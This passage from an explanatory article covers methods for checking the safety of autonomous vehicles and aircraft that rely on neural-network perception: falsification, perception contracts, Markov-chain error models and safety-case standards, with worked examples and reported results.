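3. They test the real classifier only on images from conditions that are in the larger set but not the smaller one, because only there does its answer matter.
4. They simulate the complete system in the conditions where the classifier made mistakes, to see which mistakes lead to a violation.

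For example, suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a stopped vehicle and must stay at least 5 m away for the next two seconds. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop. With a perfect classifier, the car is safe if it starts at least 15 m away. If the classifier never detects the vehicle, the car covers 20 m in two seconds and must start at least 25 m away to be safe. The engineer therefore needs images of vehicles between 15 and 25 m away, rather than at 40 m, where a misclassification cannot break this requirement.

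Dreossi and colleagues also varied properties of a road scene rather than individual pixels: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested two well-known image classifiers on 1,000 such scenes. AlexNet tended to miss cars between the road's two lanes. Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes, but one was surrounded by correct answers, so a coarser search could easily have missed it.

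More recently, *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a language model for the search. In one example, the model looks for throttle and brake signals that make a simulated vehicle violate a formula. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* inserts false perceptions, such as phantom objects, directly into a driving simulation instead of using images. This method shows which perception failures the rest of the car can tolerate, but not how often a real network would produce them.

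Other researchers generate the camera images themselves. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a model that generates views from several cameras in real time as the simulated car moves. In the BoschDreams system, an AI agent takes a report of a real failure, finds a similar recorded drive and edits it, for instance by adding a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle. The model then renders the scene for seven cameras. The controller under test can change its action only every 0.8 s, so it gets two or three decisions in a two-second encounter, whereas the car in the running example takes a sample every 0.1 s.

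A violation found this way is useful evidence even if the simulator is imperfect, because engineers can try to reproduce it on a test track. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because it may have missed a dangerous scene, or the network may make errors on real images that it does not make on generated ones. Dreossi and colleagues write that one cannot expect to prove such systems correct.

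### Proving safety under a perception contract

A perception contract is a statement of how wrong the network may be in each state. For every true state x, it gives a set M(x) of permitted outputs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the network's output is in M(x).
- Correctness: the system meets its requirement whenever all outputs are in M(x), whichever ones occur.

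If correctness and conformance both hold, and the states considered include every state the system can reach, the system is safe. Engineers can settle correctness by a proof about the controller and the physics, and they can test the network's conformance on labelled images.

For the car in the worked example, the contract could permit an overestimate of 0.5 m when the true distance is above 15 m, and of half the difference between the true distance and 15 m when the car is closer. An estimate above 12.5 m then implies a true distance above 10 m, so a controller that stops when the estimate falls to 12.5 m is safe. Repeated calibration failed to reach this threshold, but the contract gives it immediately because it covers distances that a cautious driver never reaches.

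Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. Light affects the network's accuracy, so their algorithm looks for lighting conditions under which the landing is provably safe. The algorithm learns a contract from images and computes every state the aircraft could reach under that contract. If some of those states are outside the boxes, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions far from the normal ones, and tries again.

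After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a contract under which all landings were safe. The contract excluded very dim and very bright light, and also some nearly normal light when the sun was at a certain angle, because glare then hid the runway's features. Li and colleagues simulated 30 landings in the remaining conditions, and all were safe. Of ten landings in the excluded conditions, eight were unsafe.

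The proof does not cover those 30 landings, because the network did not always meet the contract. It met the contract on 92.4% of the images used to build it and on 98.6% of the images in the 30 landings. Each landing had about 1,000 images, so an average of 14 outputs per landing fell outside the permitted set. One of the 30 aircraft left the region that the algorithm had computed as reachable, though it stayed within the required boxes. The direct evidence of safety therefore comes from the simulations, and 30 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9.5% at 95% confidence. The contract is more useful for predicting where problems will occur than how often. Li and colleagues note that their conformance figures apply only if images in use come from the same distribution as those in the test.

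A contract describes which outputs each true state could produce, but the controller of a moving car has only the output. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) reverse the contract to compute the set of true states that could have produced the current output. Their system then controls the car as if it were in the riskiest of those states. If an estimate of 12.5 m could come from any distance between 10 and 12.5 m, the system controls the car as if the distance were 10 m.

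The correction was tested on lane keeping and distance keeping in the CARLA simulator, in 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With the neural networks, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened those drives by 2.8% on average. In the remaining 12, the true state was outside the computed set at some point.

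The 12 failures were spread unevenly among the controllers. Before the correction, each controller had 15 unsafe runs, on the same roads, in the same weather and with the same networks. The correction made all 15 safe with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third. The controllers steer the car into different positions, and the networks' errors depend on position, which probably explains much of the difference. Some controllers may also tolerate the same error better. Miao and colleagues learned the sets of possible states from three hours of driving with a safe controller, and such data contain few views from a car that is leaving its lane.

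### Replacing the network with its error rates

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate how probable a failure is, instead of trying to rule it out. They remove the camera and network from the model of the taxiing aircraft and put in a table of measured error rates. Each step of the model then works as follows:

1. The model draws an estimated position and heading, with the probabilities measured for the aircraft's true position and heading.
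2. The controller uses the estimates to turn left, turn right or go straight.
3. A simple model of the aircraft's motion gives its next position and heading.

The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all paths that end off the taxiway. The size of the network doesn't affect this calculation. The chain includes the feedback because the error rates change with the aircraft's position.

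The published numbers are enough to follow one step by hand. Suppose the aircraft is at the far right and heading right. It leaves the taxiway if the controller goes straight, which happens after either of two mistakes:

- The network places the aircraft in the centre (probability 0.24) and gives its heading as straight (0.377). The product is 0.090.
- The network correctly places it on the right (0.76) but reports that it is heading left (0.107). The product is 0.081.

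The combined chance of leaving the taxiway at the next step is 17%. For an aircraft at the far left and heading left, the same calculation gives 1.6%, because the network recognizes a left heading 96% of the time.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that position and heading errors are independent. The chain also assumes that errors are independent from one image to the next, although glare or darkness can affect every image in a run. Watson, Alur and colleagues addressed part of this problem in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) by measuring separate error rates for bright and dark images. TaxiNet's heading class was correct for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps, for an aircraft with at least a 90% probability of starting on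 the centre line and heading straight.

| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| pooled error rates | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single table for all images, as in the earlier study. Its result is ten times too high on a bright day and far too low in the dark.

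Conditions may also change in an order not known in advance. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a set of starting conditions from which each kind of stretch fails with probability at most ε, and an aircraft that does not fail ends the stretch in the same set. The probability of failure after k stretches, in any order, is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. If ε is 2%, the probability of failure over ten stretches is at most about 18%.

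These results depend on how accurate the error rates are. In 398 images taken at the far left, TaxiNet never placed the aircraft on the right, so the model gives this mistake a probability of zero. A mistake with a true rate of 0.75% would have a 5% chance of not appearing in 398 images. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to account for limited data, but their tool could handle only four time steps within two hours. Both studies assume that the test images represent the conditions of use, and Watson and colleagues rely on an expert to list those conditions. The list included darkness, but a wet taxiway that reflects the sky would have to be added and measured.

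Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It accepted 82% of images, and accuracy on those was somewhat higher (76% instead of 70% for heading). After a rejection the system takes another image, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The researchers report a very small probability of giving up, and if rejections were independent, it would happen about once in 30 million attempts. But an image taken a moment later usually has the same glare as the last one, so a real aircraft would probably give up much more often.

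### What a safety case needs

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation, such as when a camera system misses a pedestrian in glare. Under the standard, developers should identify the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations they have not yet identified. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2021, under which developers should define the conditions in which a system will operate and use data that represent them. Păsăreanu and colleagues cite this guidance and suggest that their method could help fill a gap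 in how certification measures the safety of learned components.

The three methods provide different parts of such an argument. Falsification finds triggering conditions, a contract specifies the conditions under which the controller can tolerate the network's errors, and a Markov chain converts measured error rates into a probability of failure. None of them measures the risk from conditions missing from both the simulator and the data. Developers need experience on real roads and taxiways to measure that risk, but the true state is hardest to record there.

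Because of the feedback, evidence about the camera network's errors also has to apply to the controller in use. If a manufacturer changes only the braking software, the network stays the same, but the car may start to approach pedestrians more closely. An error bound measured with the old software then no longer applies. A contract that already covers the shorter distances can still be used, and the manufacturer only has to repeat the proof for the new controller.
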